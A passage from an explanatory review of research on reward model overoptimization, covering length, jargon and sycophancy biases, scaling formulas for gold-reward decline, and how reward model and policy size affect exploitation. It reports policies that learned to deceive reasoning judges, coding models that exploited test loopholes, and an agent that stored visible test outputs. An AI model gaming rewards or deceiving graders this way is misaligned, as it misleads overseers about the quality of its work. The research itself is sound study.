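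R² measures relative influence, so it can fall even if the slope γ stays the same. In the earlier example with two cues, a more accurate reading of quality reduced the relative influence of length but not the bonus for a longer answer. The left side of the equation also sums one term per token, so it can grow with length even without a preference for long summaries. Each model also scored its own summaries, which may have varied more in length for some models than for others. The result is consistent with the Qwen comparison but is weaker evidence by itself.

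The smaller models also began to overoptimize earlier. The researchers measured quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's reference summary, as a stand-in for gold reward. They trained each size with seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the same penalties, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model overoptimized less, and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses' rewards instead of an ever larger one. Under weak penalties, though, most of the 6.9B models still peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

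Reliance on length can't fully explain the overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with a length correction, it still overoptimized, possibly more severely. This experiment, like any with DPO, can't separate the effect of a better reward model from that of a better policy.

### Which features strong reward models still favor

Reliance on length and style can fall with size and still be large in the models that developers use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), tested reliance on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to contain more of the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions of each answer had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three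 people judged each pair.

Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data, scored the pairs. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, compared with 34% for people, and the version with more jargon in 48%, compared with 21%. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

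Some of these patterns were only weakly present in the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time, and responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5% of the time.

This kind of test is very sensitive, which affects how to read the +0.36. If two answers have the same content, even a weight on length too small to override quality decides which one scores higher. The results for jargon and vagueness are more worrying because people usually preferred the plainer or more specific version, so the feature outweighed something readers cared about in the reward models' scores. Some of the disagreement between the models and people is also noise, since the human judges often disagreed with one another, most of all about length.

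Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over the four reward models, so their results don't show how reliance changes with size. They also include three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are presumably much larger. The judges chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were close to people on this feature, so greater size evidently didn't keep the judges from favoring sycophantic answers.

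Reliance on length can also change direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including the one that led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. For each grade-school math problem, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer of similar length, and then with a correct answer almost three times as long. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, chose the concise correct answer 50% of the time and the long one 84% of the time. The four newer models chose the concise correct answer 75% to 85% of the time and the long one 8 to 25 percentage points less often.

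The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. A reward model that gives a correct answer a lower score for being long still relies on length. φ would keep falling as a model went from favoring long answers to penalizing them, so a falling φ could hide this change. WorldPM's φ stayed above the voters', so its models had not begun to penalize long answers.

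The audit found other spurious features in all five models:

- **Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points.
- **Sycophancy.** The researchers took questions that a model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
- **Model style.** Rewards were correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. This may be the same cue as the authorship that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models picked up.

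### Small and large versions of the same reward model

Two of the audited models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training procedure. One is built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the other on an 8-billion-parameter one, so comparing them is a fair test of the effect of size. The table uses the results of Fein and colleagues.

| Measure | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 69.8% | 85.4% |
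| Prefers the user's wrong answer | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is long | 11.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Average correlation with model style | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The larger model was much less sycophantic and penalized hedging somewhat less, but it penalized long answers no less. A plausible reason is that both models learned the length penalty from the curated data, whereas resisting a user's wrong suggestion depends on knowledge of the right answer, and the larger model has more knowledge. The sycophancy figures aren't perfectly comparable, because each model's figure covers only the questions that model could answer.

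*BIASREDUCER*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), includes another pair from one series, the GRM reward models built on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Here size made almost no difference:

- On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the 3B model scored 48.9% and the 8B model 50.9%.
- On JudgeBiasBench, a set of pairs designed to expose biases, both scored 70.1%.
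- On pairs from Chatbot Arena chosen because style conflicts with the human preference, they scored 36.2% and 34.1%.

The two GRM models differ in size by less than threefold, compared with about tenfold for the Qwen2.5 models and thirteenfold for the Skywork ones, so a modest trend could easily go undetected. They are also built on different releases of Llama. Training seems to matter more than size over this range. A 1.7B Skywork model scored 60.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, well above the 8B GRM model, but only 22.9% on the Chatbot Arena pairs.

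Liu and colleagues then changed only the weights of each reward model's final layer, to make its scores less dependent on features such as length and confidence. On the hard part of RM-Bench, this raised the 3B model's score to 54.1% and the 8B model's to 63.9%. The larger model apparently already had better information about correctness, but its final layer gave too much weight to style. The JudgeBiasBench results don't support the same conclusion, because the edited 3B model scored higher there, at 78.9% against 74.7% for the edited 8B model.

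Fein and colleagues' hedging results help explain why a larger model can do better on conflicting pairs and still show the same bias in an audit. When both versions of an answer were correct and only one was hedged, the small and large Skywork models preferred the confident version about equally often. On math questions that the models had otherwise got wrong, the rates were 99.4% for the small model and 99.7% for the large one. The larger model lost less accuracy only when a confident wrong answer competed with a hedged right one, where its better ability to recognize correct answers could offset the effect of tone. A policy in training can often change its tone without changing its answer, and in those cases the larger reward model offers almost no more protection against the bias than the small one.

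## What happens when a policy is trained against small and large reward models

Testing a reward model on fixed pairs can show that it favors confident or long answers, but not how far a policy will exploit that preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this across a thousandfold range of reward model sizes, and much of the later work on overoptimization follows their method.

### How gold reward rises and falls

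Gao and colleagues took all their models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a gold model with 6 billion parameters, proxies with 3 million to 3 billion, and a policy with 1.2 billion. The gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers optimized the policy against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy rated highest answered a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, the one it rated highest was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the gold score for this one recovered when even more responses were sampled. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose smoothly to a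 peak and then fell as the number of responses grew, while proxy reward kept rising.

Two short formulas describe the gold curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold reward since the start. Then

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(a − bd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d)

The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each proxy. A larger a makes gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner. They chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable when d is very small, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

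### Finding the peak

For best-of-n sampling, R equals ad − bd². The slope of that curve is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b),

where the gain is a² / (4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gain is b × d. If optimization continues, best-of-n sampling loses its entire gain by the time d is twice its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses it when d is about 2.7 times that value.

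The coefficients in the next table are invented. Both proxies have the same a but different values of b. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| | Small proxy | Large proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: a and b | 0.8 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.16 |
| d at the peak | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Responses per prompt at the peak | 34 | 1,400 |
| Gain at the peak | 0.64 | 1.00 |
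| Reinforcement learning: a and b | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.4 |
| d at the peak | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |

A developer who used the small proxy to choose among 1,400 responses would get a gain of 0.44, about a third less than from choosing among 34. The developer couldn't detect this from the proxy score, which would be higher than before. In the reinforcement learning example, reducing b by one fifth raises the best achievable gain by about a third and lets the policy move 2.7 times as far in KL divergence before quality declines. The effect is this strong because the ratio a/b appears in an exponent.

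### What changed with the size of the proxy

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the coefficients changed fairly smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size, and b fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every proxy size, so small and large proxies differed only in b. Policies trained against larger proxies therefore reached a higher peak, and reached it later. Similarly, smaller models began to overoptimize earlier in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments.

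Gao and colleagues suggest what a and b might represent. If a proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, selecting for a high score selects partly for noise. When both are normally distributed and independent, the real share of an apparent gain is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With a quality variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Noise like this reduces the gain but never makes gold reward fall, so it can explain a lower value of a but not the decline.

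The decline requires an error that grows as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, if a proxy has learned that longer is always better, the policy can keep adding length long after it has stopped helping. They think errors of this kind account for most of b. If so, the rules that larger proxies learned held up better outside the training data, as would happen if larger proxies relied less on spurious features. But the experiment didn't measure length or any other feature, so it can't confirm this.

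With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs. Above that threshold they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. It is surprising that the threshold was similar for all sizes, because a larger pretrained model has already learned more about what makes an answer good and should need fewer comparisons. The researchers note that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to their setup.

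Repeating the same comparisons didn't help either. Proxies had a held-out loss of 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, where 0.693 is chance. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of size. If that were generally true, a larger reward model would be safer only because it predicts the labels better, and a small one trained on enough additional data would be just as safe.

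### What a gold model can't show

The gold model's labels are correct by definition, but people sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this gap between labels and intentions is a further source of overoptimization, which their experiment leaves out. A proxy that fits human labels more closely will also fit the raters' mistakes more closely, so a fall in b with proxy size might not mean the same improvement for people.

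The other difficulty is that larger proxies are more similar to the gold model. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model and shared its architecture, while the smallest had 1/2,000 as many. The largest proxies were probably the most likely to share the gold model's errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error raises its score on both models. The smooth fall in b could therefore combine a real gain in robustness with a growing overlap in errors. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real training.

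According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture completely. This rationale is weakest for the largest proxies, which are nearly as capable as the gold model. A gold model far larger than every proxy and from a different family would provide stronger evidence, and some of the newer experiments use one.

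### How far a policy can safely go

The early gain on the gold curve is nearly proportional to d, as expected if scores are normally distributed. The best of n independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is typically about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of roughly log n, so its gain is about σ√2 × d. With a perfect reward and normally distributed scores, the gain would keep rising along this line and never peak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact limit that holds for any distribution of rewards and gives this line as a special case. In the paper's tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, while DPO and two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short.

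Errors in a proxy reward model do more damage when the KL penalty is weak. If training maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, the error multiplies that response's relative probability by 2.7 when λ is 1, and by 55 when λ is 0.25. The loss compared with training on the gold reward therefore grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. A developer who halves the errors can also halve λ at the same risk, so a more accurate reward model allows a weaker penalty.

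A penalty doesn't correct the errors, though. Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold reward with or without a penalty, so it had the same effect as stopping early. A developer can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model several times during training. If a and b stay constant and k rounds divide the distance d equally, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an additional gain of b × d × log k, which is larger for a small proxy with a large b. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and found less overoptimization in later rounds, but diminishing gains.

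How much optimization a reward model can support also depends on its data, and the 2022 experiment found no clean rule for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and show that no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. A policy knows nothing about the quality of any others, so the best it can do is to find the best relevant response among those 2M. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise this limit. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so five hundred times the data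 buys 37% more.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3-based proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each one measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peaks rose in proportion to √(log M), as the theory predicts. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation at each proxy size, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern weakened slightly but persisted when a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

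Shared errors are less of a concern here than in the 2022 experiment, because the gold model and the proxies differ widely in size and come from different families. But the good fits describe the shape of the curve at each size and don't measure how much a larger proxy helps. The researchers added data by adding prompts, so the larger datasets also covered more topics. They also didn't train any policies. They only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, which can't find responses that the model would almost never write.

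### Large reward models in real training runs

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained against the largest reward model scored best on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style. The policy trained against the 7B reward model scored much higher without the adjustment than with it, because it had raised its reward by writing longer answers, as its training curves show. Answer length stayed much more stable under the 72B reward model. This is direct evidence that a larger reward model can reduce the exploitation of one spurious feature, length, and it doesn't depend on a gold model that shares the proxy's training labels.

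The 7B reward model also made training fragile. In the basic setup, the policy was best at step 350, before training collapsed. Limiting extreme rewards and changing how the loss was averaged moved the best version to step 950. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without such measures or the KL penalty, as we would expect from the argument about errors and λ. The comparison isn't exact because the 72B tests used a different policy.

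Larger reward models have not prevented overoptimization in longer runs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the gold judge. They trained three policies against each judge. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, larger judges generally delayed the decline in gold score and raised its peak. The gold judge was from a different family and many times larger than any of them, which makes it harder to attribute the benefit of size to quirks they shared with it. By the end of training, however, gold scores had fallen in every run, while most policies were earning the maximum score from their own judge. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

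Liu and colleagues read the outputs of policies trained against 4B and 8B judges that reasoned before scoring, and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of answering well. The same outputs deceived the gold judge, so gold scores kept rising to the end of training and the problem seemed solved. They also deceived GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers trained judges without it, gold scores rose and then fell as usual. A proxy can therefore resemble the gold judge so closely that the same outputs fool both, and the gap between their scores is no longer a reliable sign of overoptimization. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could do so.

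### Larger judges and more accurate judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of judges over a wider range, on short-story writing, a task where no program can check the answer. They trained their gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 other pairs, which they used to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

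They made two versions of each judge. One gave its verdict directly and was trained to imitate the gold labels. The other wrote out its reasoning first and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. They then trained the policies with an online form of DPO. For each prompt, the current policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the policy is updated on that choice. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with those of other policies, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

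Larger judges trained better policies. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the average of the five highest ratings was 1467 with a 4B direct judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. The gap between 1467 and 1630 corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. It can therefore help to use a judge larger than the policy it trains. Judges that reasoned first also improved with size, but less steadily, with the 8B judge doing slightly better than the 14B one (1488 against 1437).

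A line fitted to all 16 runs gives 136 points for each doubling of a direct judge's size and 116 for each doubling of a reasoning judge's size. These figures come from only one run for each combination of sizes and judge type, so they aren't a reliable forecast for larger judges. The gold judge also selected the best moments of each run, which makes every run look better than it typically was.

Accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy. At every size, the reasoning judge matched more of the gold labels than the direct judge, but the direct judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Averaged over all eight, the direct judge's policies rated about 110 points higher. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful.

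A comparison within a single training run avoids that problem. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at seven stages, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy against each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one. This is only one comparison, but it fits other findings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always mean a better result after training. Its explanation is that most of the reward models already scored above 90 on RewardBench, and that susceptibility to exploitation mattered more than the remaining differences in score.

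Two equally accurate reward models can affect a policy differently, depending on which mistakes they make. Suppose each gets 80% of story pairs right. One makes its mistakes at random, so on average it still pushes the policy toward better stories. The other is wrong whenever the weaker story has a dramatic first line, so the policy can learn to open every story that way and win comparisons it should lose. Because the policy writes the stories being compared during training, a mistake that affected few of the original pairs may come to affect most of the new ones.

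In one run, a 4B policy's rating from the 4B reasoning judge it was trained against rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings come from a different set of comparisons, so they can't be compared with the figures above. Across the eight matched comparisons, policies trained against reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained against direct judges lost 60.

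A high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing either. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage had the same opening line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect this repetition, which would be obvious to someone who read twenty of them. The ratings don't show whether the shared line raised the stories' ratings or just didn't lower them.

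Raychev and colleagues checked part of their result with another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They used it to compare the best stories from 4B policies trained against direct judges with the best from 4B policies trained against reasoning judges. The training judges were either 4B or 14B. Stories from the policies trained against direct judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They won 17 of 40 when the training judges were 4B and 25 of 40 when they were 14B.

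The researchers call the check inconclusive, and it doesn't settle which kind of judge trains better writers. It does suggest that the gold judge's preference for the direct judges' stories was partly specific to that judge. The gaps in gold rating imply that those stories should have won about three quarters of these comparisons, well above the top of the interval. Some of the difference may come from the second judge's instructions, which listed criteria such as originality and told it not to favor length. The gold judge was itself a direct judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have favored policies trained against judges similar to it. The benefit of size may be overstated for the same reason, since the 14B judge was the closest in size to the gold judge. The second judge didn't compare policies trained against small and large judges.

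## Whether larger policies exploit the same flawed reward more

A larger reward model usually leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit, but a larger policy might undo some of that benefit by finding errors that a smaller one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence for this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote flawed rewards for simulated tasks such as traffic control, then varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

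In one task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger networks stopped before the highway, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on it. Stopping raised the average speed but left the car stranded. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition. A developer who tests only smaller agents may get no warning of it.

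Gao and colleagues found that larger language models did not exploit the same flawed reward more. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The two policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how much the proxy overrates a policy, was also nearly the same. The larger policy wrote better responses from the start and gained less from optimization. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

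For best-of-n sampling, equal KL divergence means that both policies chose from the same number of responses. The proxy therefore seems to have misjudged the larger policy's responses about as badly as the smaller one's. Pan and colleagues' agents had to learn the harmful behavior from scratch, and small networks failed to learn it. Both of Gao and colleagues' policies were pretrained and could probably already write the kind of text that the proxy overrated, so greater ability would have made little difference. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes, one five times the other.

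### Earlier decline under judges that reason

In story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, larger policies declined earlier under one kind of judge. The researchers trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps, using 4-billion-parameter judges that either reasoned first or answered directly. The last column shows how much higher the average of each policy's five best gold ratings was with the direct judge than with the reasoning judge.

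| Policy size | Peak under the reasoning judge | Advantage of the direct judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end | −19 points (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | Near the end | 94 points (48 to 134) |
| 4B | Around step 320 | 141 points (93 to 189) |
| 8B | Around step 130 | 243 points (189 to 343) |

Under the reasoning judge, the 8B policy still reached the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would prefer it, but would have much less time to notice the decline. Under the direct judge, the 8B policy kept improving until step 450 and was the best policy in the study. Across all runs, each doubling of policy size was associated with 176 more points under direct judges and 119 more under reasoning judges.

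Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say their results don't identify a mechanism. Some exploitation of the direct judges may also have gone undetected because the gold judge was similar to them. Raychev and colleagues measured the peaks in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured theirs in KL divergence. If a larger policy changes more with each step, it could peak at an earlier step but the same KL divergence, and the two findings would be compatible.

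### The ability to find an exploit

Some flaws are much harder to find than a judge's preference for a certain style. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes, and a complete set of tests served as the gold reward. The researchers counted a program as reward hacking, a common name for exploitation, if it earned at least 80% of the proxy reward and less than 10% of the gold reward.

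By the end of training, 8% of the programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model were hacks, compared with 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. The researchers also showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how. From smallest to largest, the models gave clear answers to all three questions for 10%, 62% and 78% of the hacks. The smallest model had apparently not learned enough about the tests to exploit them.

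The 14B model began to assess correctness clearly at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at step 47, and to explain how to exploit them at step 103. Frequent hacking began only around step 164. The share of programs passing the complete tests rose to 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share passing the flawed tests reached 86%.

There is also some causal evidence. When the researchers removed the directions in the network's internal state corresponding to these abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy measured without the flawed tests fell only from 61% to 59%. But the intervention also caused more ordinary failures on the flawed tests.

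A model can keep the ability to exploit a reward after it stops doing so. When Beigi and colleagues switched the 14B model to the gold reward, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could explain the hacks about as well as before. After they restored the flawed reward, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps. A low rate of exploitation in a large policy may therefore mean only that hacking doesn't increase its current reward.

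The jump between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is large, but it may not mark a fixed threshold. All the models had the same training budget, and even the 14B model needed most of its run to start hacking regularly, so the smallest model might have started with more training. The increase from 7B to 14B is harder to interpret because the 14B model had already been trained to follow instructions, while the 7B figures match those given for a base model. Instruction training alone raised the 7B model's score on the questions about hacks from 62% to 74%.

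### When honest work earns the same reward

A more capable policy is also better at the intended task, which can make exploits less common. Suppose that an answer can get full marks either by being correct or by exploiting a flaw. As the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty implies, training multiplies the probabilities of two answers by the same factor if they earn the same reward. It makes both more common but leaves their ratio unchanged. If the policy starts with a probability p of a correct answer and q of a successful exploit, exploits will make up

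q / (p + q)

of its full-mark answers after training. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Small policy | Medium policy | Large policy | Large policy, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer at the start (p) | 2% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Successful exploit at the start (q) | 0.01% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Exploits among full-mark answers | 0.5% | 17% | 6% | 44% |

Exploitation is highest in the mid-sized policy, because the small one almost never finds the flaw and the large one can usually do the task. On a harder task, the large policy exploits the reward more than any of the three policies did on the easier one. The formula is only a rough guide, because real training doesn't reach the ideal policy and can amplify whichever answer the policy happens to find first.

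A policy shifts toward an exploit when the exploit earns more reward than an honest solution. If the exploit passes 97% of the tests and the best honest program passes only 53%, then with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the odds of the exploit over the honest program rise by a factor of exp(0.44 / 0.1), or about 80. So partial credit for honest attempts, as in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, doesn't remove the incentive to use an exploit on problems the policy can't fully solve.

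Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that stronger models did better on tests they couldn't see. In this benchmark, coding agents try to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They can run visible tests, which check each feature separately, and revise their code until it passes. Hidden tests check whether the same features work together. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

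Nearly every model passed almost all of the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller, though never zero. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.6, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points under three methods of revising its code. Gaps also grew with the size of the task, as expected if larger tasks are harder to complete honestly. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

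Much of this gap comes from incompetence. In a typical failure, an agent built a database that handled each kind of query correctly but couldn't combine them. It passed all of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the clearest one, a program stored the expected outputs for the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden tests. An earlier version from the same run was a real attempt at the task and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the exploit because it ranked programs only by visible tests.

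SpecBench therefore shows that stronger models are more likely to build what the user wanted, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will exploit a flaw they have found. Its models differ in training as well as size, and MMLU measures capability, not parameter count. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help when an agent can already do the work but hasn't been checked on it, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

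### Size can't make a bad reward good

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied policy size within the Qwen3-VL family. The task was to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusing. A second reward also compared the answer with a reference answer, and a third added points for mentioning things in the image, using keywords to check for them. A much larger model from the same family judged which responses were reward hacking.

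| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, reference answer and keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less under all three rewards. Under the form-only reward, most of the improvement came by 8B, and hacking barely changed from 8B to 32B. Even at 32B, 54.9% of responses were worse than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning. Larger models start with better responses, so this percentage is hard to compare across sizes. Adding the reference answer to the reward reduced it to 26.4% at 32B and made the average response better than before reinforcement learning at every size. The 2B policy trained with the reference answer still hacked more often than the 32B policy trained with the form-only reward, so neither a larger policy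 nor a better reward was enough alone.

Extra information in a reward helps only if the grader can verify it. The keyword check made hacking more common at every size, since a response can mention an object without using the image correctly. On a separate chart task, Yao and colleagues had a strong model check the visual evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

The researchers also tested an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. Ability hardly matters here, because any of the models can write the phrase and honest work never earns points. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and between 67% and 68% with another, RLOO, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with a third, DAPO. The researchers think larger models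 keep more variety in their responses under DAPO, which slows the collapse into a single phrase. The effect of model size on hacking can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

### How strong the grader is relative to the policy

The rewards above could all be satisfied in crude ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a more careful reward. A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, all with the same weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, three much stronger models from different companies graded the same answers.

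To measure exploitation, they looked at criteria that the grader credited at one checkpoint but hadn't credited at the previous one, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three strong judges reject / weight of all new credits.

If a policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the judges unanimously reject 39 of them, its exploitation rate is 39%. The rate started near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 points for each during training. Larger policies were neither more nor less prone to this kind of exploitation, but the strong judges gave them higher scores, so more of what they wrote was good.

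The timing contrasts with the story-writing results. The strong judges' scores peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy, and step 400, its last checkpoint, for the 32B policy. With one run at each size, this is weak evidence that larger policies train for longer before their scores decline, but it shows that an early decline isn't inevitable.

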